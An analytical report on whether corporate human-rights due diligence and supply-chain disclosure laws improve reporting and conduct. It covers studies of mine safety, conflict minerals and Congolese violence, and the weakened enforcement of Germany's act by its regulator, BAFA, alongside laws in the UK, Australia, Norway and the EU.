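The broadest comparison of these reports is Walk Free's *Beyond Compliance*, from December 2025. Walk Free, an anti-slavery organisation, worked with the data platform Wikirate to score 99 reports under the German, French and Norwegian due diligence laws, and compared them with 126 statements under modern slavery acts, 70 British and 56 Australian. Both groups of companies came from the same seven broad sectors, including energy, fashion, electronics and food. Researchers checked whether each company identified risks, disclosed incidents, offered suppliers' workers a complaints channel, and described remedies and prevention.

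| Share of companies that reported | Germany (31) | France (31) | Norway (37) | UK and Australia (126) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern slavery risks | 61% | 58% | 78% | not given |
| At least one incident of worker exploitation | 58% | 26% | 24% | not given |
| A complaints channel open to suppliers' workers | 97% | 81% | 59% | 41% |

Walk Free concludes that companies disclose better when the law defines their duties precisely. It attributes Germany's lead in disclosing incidents to a law that explicitly requires companies to report violations they have identified, and Norway's lead in disclosing risks to a more detailed rule on risk identification.

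The samples are small, so it is worth checking how much of this could be luck. The German 58% is 18 companies out of 31, and the French 26% is 8 out of 31. The gap is 10 companies, or 32 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if one drew new samples of the same size, is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 31 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 31) ≈ 0.119, or about 12 points.

The 95% interval for the gap is 32 ± 23 points (1.96 standard errors on either side), or roughly 9 to 55. Germany's lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could be modest or very large. The same calculation for Germany against Norway gives about 12 to 56 points.

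Norway's lead on risks is weaker, at 29 of 37 companies against 19 of 31 in Germany. The gap is 17 percentage points, with an interval from about −5 to 39. Because the interval includes zero, these figures don't establish that the Norwegian rule worked better than the German one.

The intervals account only for sampling error, and they treat the companies as random samples, which Walk Free does not claim they were. Walk Free says the groups are not directly comparable, because the laws and reporting periods differ. It also has a stake in the result, since it describes the study as part of a project "advocating for and strengthening" reporting on modern slavery, and the study calls well-designed due diligence laws the gold standard. The data are public, so others can check the scoring.

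A bigger problem for Walk Free's explanation is that Norway's law requires companies to report actual harm as well as risks. Walk Free's table lists Norway as having no explicit duty to disclose incidents, but the table's risk entry for the same law refers to "actual & potential risks". If Norwegian companies already had to report harm, the lack of a duty can't explain why so few did.

Company size may help explain Germany's lead over Norway in reporting incidents. Norway's act reaches companies with as few as 50 employees, and a small firm with a dozen suppliers may have had no incident to report. Size can't explain the French result, since France's law applies only to very large companies. The threat of a lawsuit may matter more there, because a French company that admits to an incident may be giving evidence to someone who wants to sue it, whereas the German act creates no new right to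 damages. German companies also have to complete the regulator's questionnaire, and it is harder to skip a direct question than to leave a topic out of a free-form report. Any of these could account for part of Germany's lead. To separate them, researchers would need to follow the same companies before and after a legislature added one specific item to the report.

The result for complaints channels is firmer. Germany leads Norway by 37 points, with an interval of about 20 to 54. But the German and French laws require companies to set up the channel as well as describe it, so the high figures may be due as much to the duty to set one up as to precise reporting rules.

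Incident reports were vague even when companies had an explicit duty to report. Walk Free found that companies grouped incidents under headings such as "social standards" or "human resources" and said little about what had happened, where, or to how many people. Few said whether they had confirmed or resolved a complaint. Under the three due diligence laws, 74% of companies mentioned a process for remedying harm, but only 11% of those described remedies that met workers' needs, such as compensation.

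A specific duty, then, probably makes a company more likely to address a subject, but not to say much about it. California's SB 53 lists ten matters for a frontier AI framework to cover, so developers will probably include a section on each but may say little in it. The words "in detail" in New York's law are an attempt to get more substance. How well developers' actual frameworks cover these matters is a separate question.

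### Why candour can be punished

Suppose two retailers each have 200 suppliers, 20 of which withhold wages. The first retailer inspects 150 suppliers, finds 15 offenders and reports them all. The second inspects 20, finds two and reports both. A shopper or investor who compares the reports may well favor the second retailer because it reports fewer cases, although it has just as many offending suppliers and has found far fewer of them.

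The number in a report is the product of three things:

cases reported = cases that exist × share the company finds × share it discloses

The first retailer would therefore report 20 × 0.75 × 1 = 15 offenders, and the second would report 20 × 0.1 × 1 = 2. A retailer that had only two offenders and found both would also report two, as would one that found ten and disclosed a fifth of them. Readers can't tell from the figure alone which of these companies to trust, and a company can lower its figure by searching less or disclosing less.

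Walk Free calls this a "transparency paradox" and suspects that companies play down details to avoid scrutiny. ACSI described a similar pattern in the first Australian statements as a "race to the middle", in which most companies tried to satisfy the law without disclosing more than their main competitors. This makes sense if the first company to admit a problem attracts all the attention.

*Does Readability of Textual Disclosures in Modern Slavery Reports Pay Off?* (2024) examined 212 Australian statements from 2019–20 and found that companies with more readable statements had a higher market value. The link was stronger when the tone was optimistic. This is a correlation, and successful companies may have better writers and more good news to report. But if investors do respond to tone, companies may have less reason to describe abuse plainly.

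GAO estimates that 15% of companies that carried out due diligence for their 2023 conflict minerals filings could say whether their minerals had financed armed groups, and all of them said no. The companies that could trace their minerals may also have been the ones that bought carefully. But a company that suspected its minerals had financed armed groups could easily avoid the embarrassment of saying so by reporting that it could not determine the answer.

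Congress tried to make companies state publicly when their products had "not been found to be" conflict free, but a US appeals court held that this violated their freedom of speech, as Mondaq (2019) explains. French courts have instead penalised omissions. In June 2025 the Paris appeal court faulted La Poste, the postal company, for describing its risks too coarsely and ranking them by an imprecise method, according to FIR. In March 2026 a Paris court found the cosmetics group Yves Rocher at fault for a plan that discussed suppliers but left out its own subsidiaries, one of which had begun dismissing union members in Turkey eight years earlier. Courts can penalise such omissions only if someone notices what is missing and can afford to sue.

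A law can also let companies report in confidence, as SB 53 does for risks from internal use. Developers then have less reason to fear that a candid summary will bring bad publicity, but outsiders can't notice when a summary is empty.

Even a full and candid report would not establish how the company behaves. Nersessian and Pachamanova did not test whether the claims in the 17,000 statements they studied were true. Dinshaw and colleagues gave their highest mark, 89%, to Nestlé and the Australian supermarket chain Coles for transparent statements that identified serious risks and described meaningful action. They warn that a high score does not mean a company's supply chain is free of slavery, and they did not check whether any company did what it described.

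## Did companies' conduct change, or only their reports?

Some companies did change their conduct, and the best evidence comes from American disclosure laws. Mines had fewer injuries after their owners had to report safety records to investors. After California's supply chain act, large retailers and manufacturers disciplined or replaced some of their worst suppliers. The conflict minerals rule pushed companies to use audited smelters, but it also led many of them to stop buying from eastern Congo, which deprived miners of their livelihoods and probably made the violence there worse. Researchers know much less about the effects of European due diligence laws. Modern Slavery PEC concluded in its 2024 briefing that there is limited evidence on whether such laws reduce abuse.

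### What a study has to show

A convincing study needs a comparison group of similar companies that the law doesn't cover, and an outcome recorded by someone other than the company.

The comparison matters because working conditions change for many reasons. If a government raises the penalty for unpaid overtime, every buyer's suppliers may improve, including those of buyers that no due diligence law covers. Most of the studies below therefore use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group the law covers. Suppose inspectors find wage violations at 20% of the factories that supply covered companies before a law and at 14% afterwards. At factories that supply uncovered companies, the figure falls from 18% to 15%. The estimated effect is

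(14 − 20) − (15 − 18) = −3 percentage points.

Half of the improvement would probably have happened without the law. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if the law had not existed. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so.

The estimate will also be too small if companies outside the law start to copy those it covers. This may be happening in France. SKEMA Publika's *The 2017 French Duty of Vigilance Law* looks at three companies that the law affects only indirectly, including the insurer Groupama and La Banque Postale. It reports that such companies have gradually set up their own procedures for preventing harm.

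Commercial agencies sell investors environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies, but they draw heavily on what those companies publish, so the ratings are not a fully independent record of conduct. *ESG Ratings and the French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) found a statistically significant link between the French law and lower social and environmental scores. The scores alone can't explain this link. Companies may have behaved worse once they had to write vigilance plans, but it seems at least as likely that the plans alerted the agencies to problems they had missed, or that the agencies came to expect more of these companies.

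### Mine safety records in financial reports

The cleanest test involves American mines rather than foreign suppliers. Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires mine owners that report to the US securities regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public. The section put them where investors would come across them, without requiring mines to be safer.

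Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines whose owners had to disclose safety records with mines whose owners did not. Government citations for violations and injuries both fell by about 11% relative to the comparison mines. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, gives a slightly larger fall in injuries, 13%, from a version of the study covering 151 owners. She also notes that the researchers counted citations per hour of inspection. A plain count would also fall if inspectors spent less time at the mines.

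Christensen and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the mines became less productive, which would be expected if managers slowed work down to make it safer, but not if they only improved their paperwork. Share prices also moved around the time citations were disclosed, so investors seem to have noticed.

The study has two weaknesses. First, mine operators report injuries to the government themselves, so citations are the more independent of the two measures. Second, Congress passed the requirement a few months after an explosion killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch in West Virginia. A listed company owned that mine, and other listed owners may have been reacting to the disaster as well as to the law.

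Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* takes the result as a sign that disclosure is working as a way to bring about social change. Mines are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. By law, government inspectors visit every underground mine in the United States several times a year, and the company that publishes the inspection record also runs the mine or owns the firm that does. A clothing brand has no such record to publish and doesn't directly control the factory.

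### California's act and the choice of suppliers

Guoman She, an accounting researcher at the University of Hong Kong, studied a case closer to the brand's in a 2022 article in *The Accounting Review*. California's act lets the retailers and manufacturers it covers report that they do nothing about forced labour. According to the university's summary of the article, *Power to the Stakeholders*, their suppliers' human rights performance still improved by 15%, and the suppliers broke labour laws less often.

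The act put little legal pressure on companies, and the results suggest that they were responding to outside pressure. The effect was stronger for companies that campaign groups were monitoring and for those with more socially minded institutional investors. It was also stronger for companies whose suppliers operated in countries with a higher risk of labour abuse, and for those whose customers cared more about such abuse.

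It is less clear whether the 15% improvement helped workers, because companies achieved it partly by changing suppliers. Suppose a company has ten suppliers, eight of which score 60 out of 100 for human rights and two of which score 20. The average is 52. If the company replaces the two worst suppliers with others that score 60, the average rises to 60, an improvement of about 15%, even though no factory has changed anything. Workers at the two dropped factories may now be making clothes for a buyer that checks conditions less closely.

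Still, the prospect of losing customers gives suppliers with poor records a reason to improve. Darendeli, Fiechter and colleagues (2022) found that when an outside agency gave customers new information about suppliers' social and environmental records, suppliers with low ratings lost contracts and customers. How much this pressure improves suppliers' conduct depends on whether they can see what would win the business back, and on how many other buyers don't care about their records.

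### The boycott of Congolese minerals

Dropping suppliers did the most damage in eastern Congo. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act made Congolese minerals expensive for American companies to trace and risky for their reputations to buy, so many companies bought elsewhere. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, explain that switching was easy for most of the minerals because Congo supplied only a tiny share of the world's gold, tin and tungsten and an estimated 15% of its coltan, the ore that contains tantalum.

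The boycott began years before any company had to file a report. In September 2010, two months after the act passed, President Joseph Kabila banned mining by hand in three eastern provinces. The ban lasted until March 2011. By then two coalitions of electronics companies, whose members included Apple, Dell, HP and Microsoft, had announced that they would stop buying from smelters that couldn't prove their minerals did not fund conflict. A Malaysian smelter that had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin then stopped buying there. Chinese buyers continued to buy the minerals, but at a large discount.

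Stoop and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 16% of Congo's population depends on mining by hand. They describe a broad consensus among researchers that the slowdown immediately hurt the miners and the businesses around them. Supporters of the law accepted this harm in order to cut off money to armed groups. eCALS's *Unintended consequences in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* describes work by the economist Dominic Parker and colleagues that found effects on both health and violence in the region.

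*Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) uses the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit" to explain why less money might mean more violence. An armed group that controls a tin mine can tax the miners every month, so it gains by leaving them enough to keep working and by keeping rivals away. If nobody buys the tin, the group has little left to tax. It may then do better by robbing the villages once and moving on, or by fighting for a gold mine, since gold is easy to smuggle and the boycott barely affected it.

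The data for 2004 to 2012 fit this account. According to Stoop and colleagues' summary of the study, the legislation raised the probability of looting by at least 143% and shifted battles from areas with tin, tantalum and tungsten mines towards areas with gold. They repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and 2,282 mining sites instead of 659. The additional sites mattered because survey teams had originally reached the more accessible ones, where a boycott would probably have the largest effect. In territories with an average number of gold mines, Stoop and colleagues found 44% more battles, 51% more looting and 28% more violence against civilians compared with the averages before the act.

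It's hard to say how much of this harm came from the American law and how much from Kabila's ban, which began almost immediately afterward and largely overlapped with it. But the companies' boycott and the violence both outlasted the ban.

### The shift to certified smelters

Sourcing metal through audited smelters became more common once American companies had to file reports, from 2014. Smelters melt together ore from many mines, and afterwards nobody can tell where the metal came from. The Responsible Minerals Initiative, the largest certification programme, therefore audits smelters and publishes a list of those that pass. A company that wants conflict-free tin can buy it through a listed smelter without knowing which mines the ore came from.

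*The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) compared this list with the smelters companies named in their filings. On average, the certified share of a company's smelters rose from 44.6% in 2014 to 81.9% in 2018. After a smelter gained its certificate, about 23 more companies listed it as a source. These figures are better evidence than the companies' own descriptions of their policies, because an outside programme decides which smelters qualify.

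The rise from 44.6% to 81.9% overstates how far companies changed their buying. Only 224 of the 1,328 companies that filed in 2014 listed their smelters, and 512 of 1,119 did in 2018. Those willing to publish a list may well have been the more careful buyers. Many smelters also joined the programme. In the data that Baik and colleagues used, 64 of 201 smelters had certificates in 2014 (32%) and 174 of 289 had them in 2018 (60%). A company could therefore have kept buying from the same smelters and still reported a much higher share of certified ones. The increase would still mean something, since some smelters presumably sought certificates because American customers wanted them.

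Public attention had a small effect. If a company's filing received 100 more downloads in a year, its share of certified smelters was about 1.2 percentage points higher two years later, and it was 4.5% more likely to report that it had cut off risky smelters or would do so. The average filing received only 84 downloads a year. Companies may also have faced attention from campaign groups and the press, which download counts don't measure.

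### Did the fighting decrease?

The purpose of the law was to reduce violence, and here the studies seem to contradict each other.

| Study | Years | When "after" begins | Main comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | 2004–2012 | July 2010 | Parts of eastern Congo that the policy targeted, and the rest | More looting, battles move to gold areas |
| Stoop and colleagues | 2004–2015 | July 2010 | Much the same, with more mines | More battles, looting and attacks on civilians near gold mines |
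| Baik and colleagues | 2010–2019 | 2015 | Mining and other areas, in and outside the ten countries the rule covers | About 35% fewer conflicts in mining areas |
| Rockmore and colleagues | 2004–2022 | July 2010 | Parts of eastern Congo more and less exposed to the rule | No reduction, and more violence near gold mines |

Baik and colleagues divided Africa into squares 55 kilometres wide and used three differences instead of two. They subtracted the change in conflict elsewhere in the covered countries from the change near mines, then subtracted the same figure for other African countries. This removes any trend that affected all African mining regions, such as a fall in metal prices. They estimate that conflicts in the covered mining regions fell by about 35% relative to other regions, and that the chance of at least one conflict in a given square and year fell by 3.3 percentage points.

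Much of the disagreement comes from studies using different starting dates. Baik and colleagues use 2010 to 2014, when the boycott was doing its damage, as their "before" period. Imagine that violence in some mining region stood at 100 before the act, rose to 140 during the boycott and settled at 110 after 2014. A study that compared the years after 2014 with the boycott years would find a drop of 21%. A study that compared both periods with the level before the act would find an increase in each. Both studies would be correct, but Congress could use only the second to judge whether passing the act had been a good idea.

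Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026) make this criticism directly in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*. They are US government researchers writing in their own names. People in the industry told them that companies had started preparing before the regulator finished its rule. Violence followed roughly parallel trends in more exposed and less exposed territories before July 2010, then diverged straight afterwards, with no visible jump in 2014. They estimate that violent events became 69% more likely, and battles 102% more likely, in exposed territories with an average number of gold mines.

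Baik and colleagues chose the later date because most companies still couldn't say in the first year of filing whether they used the minerals. Any benefit from better buying would have had to come later. Their result could be right about the certified smelters, and the law could still have done more harm than good overall because of what happened before that date.

The studies also cover different areas. The 35% figure covers ten countries, including Congo, Angola and Tanzania, and comes from a database of large industrial mines that doesn't cleanly separate the four minerals from others. Armed groups more often prey on small sites where people dig by hand. But the wider area probably isn't the main reason the studies disagree, because *Good Intentions Gone Bad?* (Bloem 2023) also covered all the countries the act covers, measured from the act's passage, and found no evidence of a reduction.

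The data on violence may also be misleading. The database these researchers use relied increasingly on one local project, the Kivu Security Tracker, which was the only source for 6% of violent events in eastern Congo in 2017 and 38% in 2018. An apparent rise in violence could therefore reflect better reporting. Rockmore and colleagues repeated their analysis without the events that only the tracker had reported, and the effect near gold mines remained. Baik and colleagues found a decline in violence, which extra reporting in eastern Congo is unlikely to explain because it would tend to hide a decline.

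When Baik and colleagues examined hand-dug mines in eastern Congo, their results were closer to those of the other studies. They found that conflict fell after 2014 where tin, tantalum and tungsten mines were common, and weak evidence that it rose where gold mines were common. Rockmore and colleagues found no consistent effect around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, though one of their checks may point to a fall in violence. In the text, they report more violence in the exposed territories with the fewest and the most of these mines, but the coefficients in the accompanying table are negative, which would normally mean less violence.

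There is fairly good agreement that violence increased around gold, but the rest is uncertain. The comparison may also understate the harm. If armed groups left the exposed territories to fight in less exposed ones, they raised violence in the comparison group too, which narrowed the difference between the two. Even a perfectly enforced rule might not have brought peace, since armed groups also made money from charcoal, cannabis, palm oil and extortion, and fought over land and political power.

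### French and German companies

The European laws require more than disclosure, so they might have larger effects. The best-known statistical study of the French law, Reinsberg and Steinert's *The French duty of vigilance law* (2025), measures profits. Its difference-in-differences analysis of 11,504 French firms found no significant effect on profitability. The University of Glasgow's *The French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2025) adds that revenues did not suffer either.

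This is useful evidence against business associations' predictions of serious economic damage, but it is limited because the law directly covers only very large companies, of which France has at most a few hundred. The great majority of the 11,504 firms are presumably there for comparison, and a modest cost might not show up in an average over the much smaller covered group.

Steinert concludes more broadly in the University of Zurich's *Ethical Supply Chains* that the French example shows companies can combine economic success with protecting human rights. But the analysis measured economic success, not the protection of human rights. Profits could have stayed the same because due diligence was effective and cost little, or because companies wrote a plan and carried on as before. Sections of French vigilance plans list generic risks, which makes the second explanation hard to dismiss.

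*Reflections on Changes in Corporate Practice*, a 2024 study by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), examined what happened inside companies under the French and German laws. It drew on interviews and roundtables with experts who advise multinationals, and on a review of the existing literature.

BIICL's *Changes in Internal Corporate HREDD Processes* (HREDD is human rights and environmental due diligence) reports no clear evidence that the French law had made companies more consistent in consulting the people they affect, and too little evidence to judge the German one. Large companies that consulted had generally been doing so already, under the UN Guiding Principles and similar international guidelines. Many others treated consultation as an "add-on". Some larger companies were designing complaints procedures with the people who might use them, but BIICL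 thought companies had the most left to do in this area. Both laws had improved public reporting, though fear of litigation kept much of it vague.

BIICL's *Changes in Corporate HREDD Governance* stresses the support of senior managers, which secures money and training and helps departments work together. A law can plausibly help by giving the human rights team an argument the finance department has to listen to. That would change how the company works internally, but would not by itself change conditions on the factory floor.

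Interviews can't separate a law's effect from other changes in the same years, and advisers mostly see companies that hire advisers. Advisers also have a commercial reason to think that due diligence laws matter, which makes it more significant that they could not point to clearer progress.

### What the successful cases share

Investors could respond to the mine disclosures by selling shares in a dangerous company, and campaigners could respond to the California disclosures by embarrassing a retailer. Government inspectors also recorded the outcome measured in the mine study. These cases suggest, but do not establish, that a disclosure law works when it combines an independent record of outcomes with people who will act on what companies disclose.

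Researchers can only study outcomes that somebody has recorded, so nearly every case with a measured effect will have an independent record, including the failures. In eastern Congo, for example, outsiders recorded the battles, and the number of battles increased.

A better explanation may be that companies improve whatever their audience is watching. Mining investors saw citations, and citations fell. Injuries fell too, presumably because some of the cited violations cause them. Readers of conflict minerals filings saw the names of smelters, and the share of certified smelters rose, but few of those readers were following events in the villages around the mines. According to *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*, companies covered by British carbon reporting rules shifted emissions to foreign suppliers, especially those with whom they had long and close relationships,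 so a reader who looked only at a company's own emissions would have missed the shift.

A company's response also depends on how much control it has over the mine. A mine owner can usually fix a dangerous mine for less than it would cost to abandon it, but an electronics company several steps removed from a Congolese tin mine can find another source much more easily than it can make the mine safe. A law that penalises a company for its ties to a bad supplier, but not for cutting those ties carelessly, encourages the company to leave. The Guiding Principles address this problem by directing companies to consider whether leaving would make people worse off, but section 1502 has no such requirement.

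California's SB 53 will be difficult to study in the same way. It covers the large frontier developers all at once, leaving few similar companies to compare them with, and the developers themselves write the risk summaries and incident reports. The nearest equivalent to a mine inspector's citation would be a set of safety tests that outsiders ran on every developer's models every year, starting before the law took effect. Even with such tests, the mine and mineral studies suggest also checking for harm that the tests don't measure.

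## How have public authorities enforced due diligence laws?

Public authorities have enforced due diligence laws mostly through questions and advice, and rarely through penalties. Germany gave its regulator about 100 posts and the power to fine companies, but the regulator had fined none by the end of 2024. In 2025 the government told it to drop most proceedings that could lead to fines. British ministers have not used their power to take companies to court, and Australia's act contains no penalties. The EU directive provides for much larger fines, but the EU reduced the fines and the number of companies covered before the rules applied to anyone.

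### Germany's regulator before the cuts

BAFA, the federal export control office, started work on the Supply Chain Act in January 2023 with 22 people and had 97 by April 2024. These figures come from the Bundestag's *Position der Bundesregierung zum Lieferkettengesetz und zur Arbeitsweise des Bundesamtes* (2025), which contains the government's written answers to opposition members. In November 2023, 34 of the unit's 87 staff were on loan to other work, as were 22 of 95 a year later, so the practice predates the present government.

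BAFA can order a company to act, fine it, and have it excluded from public contracts. It preferred what it calls a cooperative approach, checking companies and also helping them. In 2024 it carried out 851 checks on its own initiative. If each check concerned a different company, BAFA checked about one in six of the roughly 5,200 companies the law covers. It concluded that the great majority were implementing their duties well or very well, as the law firm ADVANT Beiten reported to clients in its *Update of German Act on Corporate Due Diligence Obligations in Supply Chains* (2025).

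It is hard to judge how reliable these marks are. BAFA has not published the checking manual or the scoring grid it uses. *Stellungnahme zum 16. Bericht der Bundesregierung über ihre Menschenrechtspolitik* (Pitz 2026), a statement to a parliamentary committee, describes a case in which BAFA found no sign of a breach without contacting the people affected, although their names had appeared in the press. Pitz works for the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which supports complainants, so this is one side's account. But a regulator that reads a company's documents without asking its suppliers' workers will have trouble detecting symbolic compliance, because a merely symbolic programme will still have its documents in order.

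BAFA had received 557 complaints by the time of the government's answers in October 2025, but 76% concerned companies or matters the law didn't cover. It decided to look into 74 of the complaints. By the end of August 2025 it had closed 46 of these cases without issuing an order, a warning or a fine.

Pitz regards the complaints procedure as inaccessible, but the government does not. Pitz reads the large share of misdirected complaints (76%) as evidence that workers can't find out which companies the law covers. BAFA publishes no list of those companies, and they don't have to name their suppliers, so a seamstress may not know that her factory sews for a German brand. The complaint form is available in four languages. BAFA also treats an anonymous complaint as a tip, so the sender has no formal role in the case. Some of the misdirected complaints may have come from people with other grievances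 who tried every available office, and the published figures don't separate the two groups.

BAFA may have achieved something even without imposing fines. In 2023 truck drivers from Georgia and Uzbekistan went on strike in Hesse over unpaid wages, and they received their money after BAFA stepped in. Pitz, who is otherwise critical, counts this as a success for the law. A company that expects a fine may pay what it owes before the regulator imposes one, and such a case would appear in the statistics as a check closed without a penalty. This explanation depends on companies believing that a fine is possible.

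### The instruction of September 2025

The coalition that took office in 2025 had agreed to abolish the reporting duty and to limit penalties to "massive" human rights violations. The cabinet approved a bill making these changes on 3 September. On 26 September, before parliament had debated it, the economics ministry, with the labour ministry's agreement, instructed BAFA to act largely as if the bill had passed. BAFA was to stop reviewing company reports, expand its communication work and impose fines only for serious allegations. The government said it wanted to avoid legal uncertainty during a long legislative process.

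*Immediate Relief for Companies under the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act*, from the German auditors' chamber (WPK), says that the bill would delete nine of the law's thirteen offences. BAFA had to drop any proceedings based on those nine and start no new ones. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the four remaining offences would be failing to take preventive measures against a human rights risk, failing to take remedial measures, failing to draw up or carry out a plan for remedying a problem, and failing to set up a complaints procedure.

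Risk analysis is not on that list. Since November 2024, BAFA's unprompted checks had focused on whether companies regularly analysed their risks and whether they had adopted a human rights policy statement. BAFA could continue these checks, but companies that failed them no longer faced fines.

In Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning rules, this reduces P1, the penalty for not planning, to almost nothing, while some of P2, the penalty for not acting, remains. BAFA can fine a company that maps its suppliers, finds locked fire exits and does too little about them, but a company that never looks has no such finding in its files. The duty to look is still law, but neglecting it may now be the cheapest way to avoid a penalty.

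The government's definition of "massive" makes the change even larger. It told parliament that the term covers breaches of duty in which any protected right has actually been violated. On this reading, BAFA couldn't act until a violation had occurred. The offences that remain in the bill seem broader, since a company can fail to prevent a risk that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Companies and their lawyers have to guess which interpretation BAFA would apply.

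On 7 November 2025 BAFA switched off the online form for company reports, according to Taylor Wessing. The statute still required the reports. The bill would abolish that duty retroactively to January 2023 but still require companies to keep internal records. Pitz argues that the instruction violated the separation of powers, because a ministry suspended rules that only parliament could repeal. She adds that the previous government had already postponed the reporting deadlines in 2024 and refrained from penalising late reports.

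### Thirty-eight people for 5,200 companies

The Bundestag first debated the bill on 16 January 2026 and sent it to committee. Meanwhile, the regulator, BAFA, had fewer staff enforcing the law, although the law had not changed. The Bundestag's *Personalausstattung des Bundesamts für Wirtschaft und Ausfuhrkontrolle beim Vollzug des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2026), a second set of government answers, reports that the unit had 101 posts and four lawyers in July. Forty people were working on the Supply Chain Act, and BAFA had moved 43 others to different work, including 19 who were processing subsidies for electric cars.

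ZDFheute's *Reiche und die Lieferketten*, an investigation by the public broadcaster, reported in August that 38 people were working on supply chain control, out of 83 filled posts. The economics ministry confirmed the figures after repeated questions. Two people were running the unit's eight sections, and BAFA's vice-president had been its acting head for more than two years. The 38 staff amounted to one for every 137 companies, compared with one for every 62 a year earlier, when the unit had 84 people on the job.

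Who made this decision is disputed. The government told parliament that BAFA had reassigned the staff on its own responsibility and had only informed the ministry. ZDFheute quotes an internal letter in which the ministry "welcomes" the use of the unit's staff elsewhere. Both accounts can be true, since an office can usually tell what its ministry wants without being instructed. Jannika Jahn, a professor of public law at Trier, told the broadcaster that a staff shortage becomes a rule-of-law problem once it prevents an office from carrying out a statute. The government maintains that BAFA performs all its legal tasks in full.

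BAFA closed checks at almost the same rate before and after the instruction. It closed 386 in the first nine months of 2025, or 43 a month, and 331 in the following eight, or 41 a month. The change is clearer in new work than in closed checks.

| | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted checks BAFA expected to carry out | about 1,100 | no plan agreed |
| Unprompted checks it opened | 308 | none |
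| Checks it opened after a tip | not given | 13 |

Between January and May, BAFA finished 164 unprompted checks from old files and established a breach in 14 of them, or roughly one in twelve. Nobody had complained about the companies involved. BAFA has stopped looking for more such breaches until the ministries agree on a plan for 2026, which they had not done as of July.

BAFA received 137 formal complaints between January and 25 June 2026, more than double the monthly rate from 2023 to the summer of 2025, when it received 282 in total. It opened 85 checks in response and finished three. It also gave up developing a database of supply chain risks and had not published the guidance on remedying abuse that was due in December 2025.

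BAFA closed 11 proceedings on fines between January and October 2025 and three more by June 2026. The government did not give the outcomes, so some may have ended in a penalty, though none of the complaint cases closed by August 2025 did.

The law was still in force in August 2026, and parliament had not voted on the amendment. In July the coalition had announced a more drastic plan and promised to act in the autumn. It would adopt the EU's new thresholds unchanged, which would leave about 150 companies under the law (van Rinsum (2026), in *Reformpaket der Koalition*). On 10 November the environmental group Robin Wood was still asking supporters to write to the justice ministry about the planned rules on company liability (Otten (2026), in *JETZT*). On 8 December the government was still working on weakening the law, according to Koch (2026), in *Lieferkettengesetz*, while Germanwatch, Misereor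 and Oxfam demanded a stricter one.

German politicians still support enforcement in some areas. Retail-News' *Bundestag beschließt neue Regeln für den Handel mit entwaldungsfreien Produkten* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the same parliament approved inspection powers, turnover-based fines and criminal provisions for companies that sell coffee, cocoa, timber and other goods covered by the EU's deforestation rules.

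### Norway, the UK and Australia

Norway made the Consumer Authority, which already policed misleading advertising, responsible for enforcing its Transparency Act. The authority began mostly with guidance, since companies' first accounts of their due diligence weren't due until June 2023, and then turned to checking what they had published. It can order a company to comply and charge a running penalty until it does. It can also impose one-off penalties for repeated breaches, but only of the duties to publish an account and to answer questions from the public. It has to issue an order before it can penalize poor due diligence itself. This design makes sense because the authority can check a company's website more easily than a supplier's factory, but it also means the authority can penalize reporting failures more quickly than poor due diligence.

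In the UK, the Modern Slavery Act allows the home secretary to ask the High Court for an injunction against a company that doesn't publish a required modern slavery statement. Defying the injunction would be contempt of court, punishable by an unlimited fine. No home secretary had used the power by 2024, when a House of Lords committee reviewed the law in *The Modern Slavery Act 2015: becoming world-leading again*. In 2018 the Home Office wrote to the chief executives of 17,000 businesses, threatening to name those that failed to report. The independent review of 2019 proposed warnings followed by fines as a percentage of turnover. In 2022 the government announced a bill with civil penalties but never introduced it.

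A company risks an unlimited fine only if it ignores the duty, then the minister's letter, and finally a court injunction. If it waits for the injunction and then complies, at worst it has to publish a statement, in which it may lawfully say that it has done nothing.

Australia's parliament left penalties out of the Modern Slavery Act 2018 and relied on investors, customers and a public register to encourage compliance. The minister can ask a company to explain why it hasn't complied, and can publish its name if it doesn't respond. John McMillan, a former ombudsman, carried out the official review in 2023 and found no hard evidence that the act had yet changed much for people living in modern slavery. He recommended requiring companies to have a due diligence system and penalising those that fail to report or knowingly report false information. In December 2024 the government agreed to consult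 on penalties.

Australia also provides some evidence that companies' statements can improve without fines. Its largest companies' statements improved while the act had no penalties, though those companies have institutional investors who read the statements or hire others to read them.

### The EU's cuts of 2026

The 2024 directive would have given every member state a regulator and required each state to set its maximum fine at no less than 5% of a company's worldwide turnover. The amending directive, published on 26 February 2026, replaced that minimum with a cap of 3%. Latham & Watkins' *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* (2026) sets out the other changes. The rules now cover only EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and turnover above €1.5 billion, and foreign companies with that much turnover inside the EU. Parliament and the member states also deleted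 the common rules on civil liability and the duty to adopt a climate plan. States have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply a year later.

A company with a turnover of €1.5 billion, the new threshold, could be fined at most 3% of that, or €45 million. Under the original text, its country would have had to set the maximum fine at €75 million or more.

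Coverage was cut more drastically than fines. Germany's statistical office estimated that the 2024 version would have covered about 800 German companies and that the new thresholds cover about 150. If Germany replaces its own thresholds with these, its law will no longer cover about 97% of the companies it covers now.

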